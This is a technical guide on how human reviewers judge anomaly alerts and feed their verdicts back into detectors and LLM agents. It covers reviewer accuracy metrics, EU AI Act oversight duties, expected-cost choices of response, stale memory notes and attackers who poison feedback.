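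Hidden cases should be rare and look ordinary. Reviewers who suspect a trap may check more carefully, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did, and the team would then measure their best work instead of their usual work. But rare cases produce a small sample, which makes the results imprecise. If a reviewer recognises 28 of 40 hidden attacks, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be between 55% and 82%.

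When no one knows the true cause, two reviewers can judge the same alerts separately. Simple agreement can look impressive if one verdict is much more common than the others. Suppose each reviewer calls 10 of 100 alerts attacks, and they agree on 4 of those. They also agree that 84 alerts are not attacks, so they agree on 88% of cases. Two people who picked 10 alerts at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

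κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, two researchers classified the same sample of participants' actions with 75% agreement and a κ of 0.63. Low agreement suggests that the evidence or the definitions are unclear, but reviewers can also agree and be wrong, for example if both believe the same misleading log.

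Accuracy also mixes up two things that a team should keep apart, namely how well a reviewer can distinguish attacks from other causes, and how ready the reviewer is to say "attack". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates them. Let H be the share of real attacks that the reviewer calls attacks, and F the share of other alerts that the reviewer calls attacks. Then

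d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The reviewer is reluctant to say "attack" if c is positive and says it readily if c is negative.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
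| Ben | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cleo | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling attacks from other causes, but Ana catches far more attacks because Ben wants more evidence before he reports one. If missed attacks would do serious harm, the team can ask him to report weaker suspicions. Cleo catches as many attacks as Ana but wrongly suspects an attack in half of the alerts that have other causes. Asking her to be more cautious would reduce these false suspicions but make her miss more attacks, so she needs better evidence or more training.

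How readily a reviewer should call an alert an attack depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of 1,000 alerts are attacks, Ana finds about eight of them and wrongly labels 158 other alerts as attacks, while Ben finds five and wrongly labels 23. A shop that blocks accounts whenever a reviewer reports an attack might prefer Ben.

The two formulas cover only "attack" against everything else. To cover every verdict, the team needs a table of true causes against recorded ones, which can show, for example, whether a reviewer often mistakes data faults for real changes. The team should count "undetermined" verdicts separately. A reviewer who decides 60 of 100 cases and gets 54 right is 90% accurate on those cases, while a colleague who decides all 100 and gets 75 right is less accurate but leaves none undecided. Which reviewer is more useful depends on what happens to the 40 cases the first left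 undecided.

Some hidden cases should have "undetermined" as the correct answer. If the only evidence is a slow rise in one sensor's readings, a reviewer who answers "data fault" is guessing, even if the tester did alter the sensor. Marking that answer correct would reward guessing.

A team can measure automation bias by attaching suggested causes to hidden cases and making some of the suggestions wrong. If reviewers find the right cause in 60% of cases without a suggestion, but in only 35% of cases with a wrong one, they are relying on the suggestion instead of their own judgement. Reviewers can also state how confident they are in each verdict. About 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence should be right.

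### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Two of the article's requirements bear directly on anomalies. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits and monitor it, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. The other requirements are that they can interpret the output correctly, reject or override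 it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The law does not require overseers to identify the cause of each anomaly, and it sets no minimum for how often they must be right. On automation bias, it requires awareness, which may not be enough. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw that they had handed over faulty code, yet they were almost as confident in the next round, even when they missed another defect.

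*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To meet it, overseers must understand when to act and have the power to do so. Without that understanding and power, the organisation creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm they cannot prevent. The two reviewers with 200 alerts a day would be in that position, however well trained they were.

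An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as scoring people's creditworthiness or controlling the safety of a water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The list excludes systems that detect financial fraud and would not normally include a shop's churn model, so many of the reviewers described here will work outside Article 14 even after those dates.

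## Feeding the verdict back into the system

A team uses the reviewer's verdict to decide how to respond to an anomaly, and may also use it to adjust the monitoring software or the model. These adjustments affect which anomalies people see later, so a wrong verdict can do harm long after the reviewer has closed the case.

### A response for each verdict

| Verdict | Response | Main risk if the verdict is wrong |
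|---|---|---|
| Chance | Keep watching and compare with a fresh batch | A real problem continues |
| Real change | Retrain or recalibrate, if the change harms the model and will probably last | The model learns from faulty or hostile data |
| Data fault | Repair the source and quarantine the affected records | The team sets aside true records of a real change |
| Attack | Block the accounts and preserve the evidence | The shop turns away real customers |
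| Undetermined | Switch to a safer mode and keep investigating | The service gets worse for no reason |

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities but keeps its ranking of customers. In the earlier example of label shift, the share of customers who leave rose from 10% to 20%. The shop can correct for this without retraining by multiplying every customer's predicted odds of leaving by 2.25, because the overall odds rose 2.25 times, from 0.1/0.9 to 0.2/0.8. This needs only an estimate of how many customers now leave. If a rival's offer has changed which customers leave, the ranking is wrong and the shop has to retrain.

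To quarantine records, the team marks them with the affected dates and feature and keeps them out of retraining and the reference data. It should not delete them, because a repaired pipeline may recalculate the feature from the raw logs, and the verdict may turn out to be wrong. After an attack, the team should copy the logs before it blocks anyone, because the hostile accounts may stop their activity once blocked and many systems delete old logs automatically.

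Which safer mode to use depends on the system. A bank might hold large payments until a person has looked at them, and the shop might use a simple rule to choose which customers get discounts. A team can also fall back on an older model, as some of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study did, but if the older churn model also uses page visits, a broken page counter will distort its predictions too.

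### Choosing a response before the cause is known

Suppose page visits by younger customers have fallen, and after a first look the reviewer puts the chance of a real change at 45%, a data fault at 30%, an attack at 15% and chance variation at 10%. The table gives invented costs in thousands of dollars. In the safer mode, the shop stops all retraining and uses a rule that ignores page visits to choose which customers get discounts, while the reviewer spends two days finding the cause. The costs in the safer mode row include the investigation and the right response afterwards.

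| Response now | Chance (10%) | Real change (45%) | Data fault (30%) | Attack (15%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 9.6 |
| Retrain | 3 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 11.3 |
| Repair the pipeline | 3 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 6.9 |
| Block accounts | 15 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 16.8 |
| Safer mode | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3.8 |

To get the expected cost of an action, multiply its cost under each possible cause of the anomaly by the probability of that cause, then add the results. For retraining, this gives 0.10 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.15 × 30 = 11.25.

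Real change is the most likely cause, yet retraining has almost three times the expected loss of the safer mode, because it does great harm if the data are faulty or come from an attack and little if the change is real. If the other three causes keep their relative probabilities, the reviewer would have to be about 84% sure of a real change before retraining became the better choice. Repairing the pipeline also has a lower expected loss than retraining here, even though a data fault is less likely than a real change.

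The safer mode is the best choice here because it costs little whatever the cause, and the shop can end it at any time. Repairing the pipeline at once would be just as good if the safer mode cost $3,100 more in every column, and could be if the investigation took weeks. In a hospital, a safer mode that postpones treatment may be the most dangerous option.

Retraining is only partly reversible, because the team can restore the old model but can't take back the discounts the new one has already sent.

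The consequences of mistakes also matter when an AI agent gives the verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) deals with security alerts, where a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert and a person may never look at it again. Wrongly treating a harmless alert as a threat only takes up some of an analyst's time. The study therefore instructs the language model to close an alert only if it finds evidence of an innocent cause, or if the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. Finding no related threats in a search is not enough.

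Serious mistakes, in which a model closes an alert about a real attack, are common. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test of another system, in which a language model closed about 90% of false alarms but also a third to a half of the alerts whose data showed an attack. A team could let such an agent sort the queue but not close alerts, though people would then still have to read every alert.

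### How a detector learns from a reviewer's answers

A detector can use verdicts to change its ranking of anomalies. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) starts with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees. Each tree keeps splitting the records, for example by account age, until every record is alone. An unusual record usually ends up alone after only a few splits, so a short path through the tree is a sign of an anomaly.

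Every step on a path has a weight, which is 1 at the start. The score of a record is

score = −(sum of the weights on its paths through all the trees)

A record with short paths has a score closer to zero and ranks higher. The reviewer investigates the top-ranked record and says whether it is of interest. If it is not, the software adds 1 to each weight on that record's paths. If it is, the software subtracts 1 and treats any weight below zero as zero. It then reranks the remaining records.

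Suppose there is one tree and three accounts. The paths of P and Q share their first two steps, while R's path is separate.

| Account | Steps | Score at first | Score if P is not of interest | Score if P is of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | −3 | Already reviewed | Already reviewed |
| Q | 4 | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| R | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Suppose a reviewer checks P first, and Q, which resembles P, ranks above R in the queue. If the reviewer finds that P is harmless, Q drops below R, and the reviewer looks at R next. If P belongs to an attacker, Q's lead over R grows.

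Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on logs from three computers that a team of testers had attacked. Each computer had between 78,000 and 372,000 files, processes and network connections, of which only 42 to 51 were part of the attack. With feedback, the average number of reviews needed to reach the first malicious item fell from 42.7 to 2.7 on one computer, from 61.8 to 8.1 on another and from 41.4 to 21 on the third. Every answer before that first find must have been "not of interest", so the whole gain came from moving harmless anomalies down the list.

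The reviewer in these tests was a program that always gave the correct answer. The method also accepts only two answers. If a security team marks a data fault "not of interest", the detector learns to rank similar faults lower, even though the engineers who run the pipeline would want to see them. One solution is to keep a separate set of weights for each team. If the verdict is "undetermined", the weights should stay as they are.

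Other systems let analysts turn their verdicts into written rules, which are easier to read and delete than thousands of changed weights. *ALARM* finds and explains new anomalies, and gives analysts an interactive display for exploring the data and writing detection rules. Its developers tried it in case studies with fraud analysts from the financial industry, but case studies can't show how often the analysts' rules are right.

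### Updating a detector when normal behaviour changes

Many detectors learn only from normal data and flag whatever looks different. When normal behaviour changes, they flag that too. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, a paper from the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, present a method called OWAD that works in four steps:

1. It converts the detector's scores to a common scale that shows how each record compares with normal ones.
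2. It tests whether the old and new scores could come from the same distribution. If so, it changes nothing.
3. It looks for a small set of new records that, together with old records that still fit, reproduces the new distribution. A person labels only these new records and removes any real anomalies.
4. It retrains the detector on this selection, with a penalty that protects what the detector has learned from old records that still fit.

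The penalty is added to the detector's usual training error:

penalty = λ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the value of a detector parameter before the update and θᵢ* is its value afterwards. Ωᵢ is large if the old records that still fit depend heavily on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The detector can therefore change a lot where its old knowledge is out of date and only a little elsewhere.

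Han and colleagues tried the method on event logs from a Chinese power grid. The updates took place in week 9.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 18, without the update | Week 18, with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 45 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,103 | 98 |

The number of users and their file transfers had changed on device B, and a system update had changed the order in which services started on device C. The method found no significant shift on device A and made no change there, although false alarms on that device rose from 14 to 79. An operator took half an hour to label about 200 log entries.

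The grid data contained no confirmed attacks, so the test can't show whether the updated detectors still catch them. In a test on a public set of computer logs, the first update reduced the number of false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and the number of missed anomalies from 135 to 120. Han and colleagues left studying the effect of wrong labels for later work.

### What newer methods add

Some fields now use expert feedback regularly. *SNAD* (2026) describes astronomers who find unusual objects with Active Anomaly Discovery, a forerunner of Siddiqui and colleagues' method, and with a newer algorithm of their own.

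Much recent work aims to reduce the number of labels needed. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), detectors trained on a selected 10% of new samples did almost as well as those trained on all of them. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) compared budgets of 30, 50 and 100 expert labels, and 50 gave the best results on three of four datasets, so more labels are not always better. *CAShift* (2025) found that updating helped on cloud system logs, but the result depended on how many logs the method used and how it chose them.

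The timing of updates also matters, because unnecessary updates give faulty or hostile data more chances to get into the model. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares its method with OWAD and with a competing method that updates its model whether or not anything has changed.

When drift sets off an alarm, Xin and colleagues retrain their abuse detector, described earlier, on a mixture of difficult cases. About 60% of the mixture is abusive comments the model is likely to miss, 25% is harmless comments it is likely to flag, and the rest is comments on which it is unsure. After retraining, the share of abuse the model caught in a different dataset rose from 71% to 85%. But the researchers already knew which comments were abusive when they chose the mixture, and a team running a deployed system would have to label many comments first.

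Some detectors can use a reviewer's verdict without retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes a detector for factory products that stores small patches of photos of normal items and flags photos with patches unlike any of these. If a quality engineer says that a flagged item is normal, the software adds its unfamiliar patches to the store, and the correction takes effect immediately. When the detector started with only ten photos of each product, such corrections significantly improved it for 12 of 15 product types.

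When the engineer pointed out a missed defect, the software removed the stored patches closest to it, but this either had no effect or made the detector slightly worse. The engineer was again a program with perfect knowledge. Abbas and colleagues warn that a single defect labelled "normal" would corrupt the store, but they did not test this.

### Reviewed notes for language models

A team can teach a language model about a verdict without changing the model's weights. It writes the verdict as a note and adds this to the prompt, to a collection of documents the model can search (a retrieval store), or to the memory an agent keeps between tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes this general approach of improving a model's behaviour through its input. Commercial products offer something similar. For example, Microsoft's agent for judging security alerts accepts analysts' feedback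 on some types of alert, according to the company's documentation (*Security Alert Triage Agent*).

A note in the prompt influences the model on every alert, even an unrelated one, while a note in a retrieval store influences it only if the search finds the note. An agent's memory is the riskiest place, because the agent may write notes there that nobody has reviewed.

For the shop, a note might read: "Recorded page visits by customers under 25 were too low from 4 to 6 March because a data join failed. The join was repaired on 6 March." This would help an agent that came across the dip in April. Without the dates, the agent might blame the same join for a later dip that could have a different cause.

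Someone other than the author should check the note against the logs. The team can then run the agent on old alerts with known causes, once with the note and once without. *AlertGuardian* (2026) uses a similar test for alert rules. Its software replays revised rules on past alerts to make sure they still catch all the critical ones, and engineers must approve the rules before use. The replay can't protect against a problem that nobody recognised at the time, because no past alert will be marked critical for it.

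Dating notes can help a search return the current version. Searches usually look for similar wording, and an outdated note can match a question as well as its replacement does. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A standard search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 93%.

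Sorting still left the old version further down the list that the language model read, and one of the two models tested gave worse answers with the sorted list than with the unsorted one. Murshed also compared two stores that returned the same top result for every question. When the notes showed no dates, the two models' answers were 30 and 66 percentage points more accurate with the store that had replaced its old versions.

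A new note can replace an old one only if the software recognises that both are about the same thing. Exact name matching ranked the current version first for 97% of questions when every note used full names, but for 17% when later notes used short forms. A more tolerant matcher raised that 17% to 71%. A team can avoid most of this problem by giving each note a fixed identifier, such as "page-visit feature, version 3".

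A team may want to keep withdrawn notes as a record of what the agent believed when it gave a verdict, but the agent must not read them as current. Murshed found that one memory system, Graphiti, marks old notes as invalid, but its default search ignores those marks.

Other notes may depend on the withdrawn one. If the failed join turns out not to have caused the fall in March, a later note that "the repair in March restored normal browsing" is also wrong. *PACMI* (2026) records such links, marks dependent notes when their basis changes, and keeps the history. Its test data are artificial because the links alone determine which notes count as valid.

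Adding a correct note may not stop a system from acting on outdated information. *STALE* (2026) tested models in 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid, and found that they could recognise the memory as outdated and still act on it. Questions that assumed the old information was still true also misled them easily. Checking for conflicts when a new note arrived, instead of when the model needed it, improved the results substantially.

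These studies show that outdated notes do harm and that maintaining them well reduces the harm. But the studies used facts about athletes, jobs and users' circumstances, so they do not measure whether reviewed verdicts help an agent find the causes of anomalies. D'Antonio and Xie's study of a support team came closer to that task but had no control group. A team can test whether its own notes help by comparing the agent's accuracy on held-out cases with and without them.

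### When only flagged cases get labels

Reviewers investigate only the cases the detector flags, so a detector trained on their verdicts gets better at finding the kinds of anomalies it already catches but learns nothing about those it misses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, measured how an auditor's answers affect a detector of accounting anomalies. They used an artificial ledger of about 102,000 entries, including 850 anomalies of eight types. A simulated auditor reviewed 100 entries, and the detector was retrained after every 25. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same procedure without giving the detector the auditor's answers.

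| Procedure | Anomalies found in 100 reviews | Types found, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Relearning without the auditor's answers | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| Relearning with the auditor's answers | 68.3 | 3.0 |

The answers raised the number of anomalies found by 70% but did not broaden the search. In each of the three runs, a single type made up 79% to 91% of the finds. Four of the eight types never came up. An audit firm that counted only hits would think its detector had become much better, even though it still missed some kinds of irregularity. The result comes from one artificial ledger, and the improvement varied a lot between runs.

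The remedy is to audit some unflagged cases at random, which takes many hours because most of them are normal. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a bank's unflagged payments is fraudulent. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers must check about 3,000 payments, which takes 150 hours at three minutes each.

The bank can save time by checking a larger share of the payments that the detector almost flagged. For example, it might check 1 in 10 of these and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate the number of missed frauds, it counts each one found in the first group as 10 and each one found in the second as 1,000. The estimate is correct on average, but a single find in the second group raises it by 1,000. The bank should never stop checking the second group, because the detector may score a new kind of fraud as ordinary.

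### When a mistaken "normal" hides later alerts

In the example with three accounts, suppose that P and Q belong to the same attacker and the reviewer wrongly calls P harmless. That mistake moves Q below R, and the reviewer may never get to Q.

Written exceptions have the same effect and can last for years. When a rule raises too many false alarms, security teams often add an exclusion, for instance to make the rule ignore a certain program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) follows nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules. The collection's maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

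Many of these exclusions are surely correct, so the figures do not show how many attacks they hide. But the maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first, since they were no quicker to withdraw an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection for a certain kind of attack. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest this is because people usually review a rule in response to an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would lead someone to reconsider that exclusion.

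An expiry date on an exclusion forces a review even if no alert fires. A team that reviews 200 exclusions twice a year, at 10 minutes per review, needs about 67 hours a year. If nobody has time, the exclusions lapse and the false alarms come back. The team can start with exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy, which made up 12% of exclusions based on file locations. It can skip the 18% that were narrow and hard to satisfy.

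Many old rules may not be worth renewing. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes software that measures how much each fraud rule contributes. The software matched the performance of two existing systems with about half of the rules in one and a fifth in the other. However, a rule against a rare attack will look useless in such a test if the data contains no examples of that attack.

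The software can also count the alerts that an exclusion hides and show the reviewer a few of them each month. An exclusion that used to hide 10 alerts a day and now hides 500 needs another look. This works only if the hidden alerts still reach a person or program that can check them. Microsoft's *Phishing Triage Agent*, which documents a related product for checking reported emails, notes that the agent doesn't classify alerts hidden by a suppression rule, so the agent can't correct a bad rule.

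### When faulty data enter retraining

Quarantining faulty data protects the next model only if the team knows about the fault. If a reviewer mistakes a fault for a real change, the faulty data goes into the training set. Before the new model replaces the old one, it must therefore pass a test on labelled records that neither model has learned from.

Testing a detector only on the cases reviewers have corrected can hide a decline in its accuracy on new ones. For one product in Abbas and colleagues' study, a metal grid, the detector kept improving on the images in the review pool. But on images it had never seen, the chance that it scored a random defective item above a random normal one fell from 87% to 82%.

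A held-out test can also mislead. If its records come from the period of the fault, a model that has learned the fault will do well on them. A model that has correctly adapted to a real change will fail if the records all come from before that change. The team needs some older records and some recent ones whose values and outcomes a person has checked. It needs about 1,200 labelled records to measure an accuracy of 85% to within 2 points, and it can't use any of these for training.

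If a bad model gets through anyway, the team can roll back to the previous one, as Cloudflare did with its feature file. The team should store each model with its reference data, alert thresholds and notes. If it restored the old model but kept the new reference data, the monitor would treat the faulty period as normal. Rollback takes storage and discards everything the newer model learned correctly, and after a real change the old model may perform worse than the new one.

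### When attackers give the feedback

Fraudsters can report their own payments as legitimate, and groups of fake accounts can mark their own messages as "not spam". If the software treats these reports as verdicts, the attackers are training the detector. A bank should treat a customer's confirmation only as evidence for the reviewer to weigh.

Restricting who can give feedback closes the easiest route. Only people with permission to manage alerts can teach Microsoft's phishing agent. But people with useful context, such as the marketing analyst, may lack that permission and have to go through someone who has it.

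Restrictions don't help if an attacker takes over a reviewer's account or the reviewer is dishonest. A second person can confirm each verdict, but confirming 40 verdicts a day at 10 minutes each takes 400 minutes, more than the six hours one reviewer can spend on alerts. If the team requires a second confirmation only for verdicts that would silence future alerts, and there are four of these a day, it takes 40 minutes.

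The team should also record who gave each verdict and when, so that it can withdraw all the verdicts from one account. How easily the team can then undo their effect on the detector depends on the method. In the version of Siddiqui and colleagues' method described above, each verdict only adds 1 to certain weights or subtracts 1 from them, so the software can reverse it exactly if it keeps the running totals, including those below zero. If a neural network was trained on the false verdicts, the team has to restore a version from before the first one and retrain it on the verdicts it still trusts.
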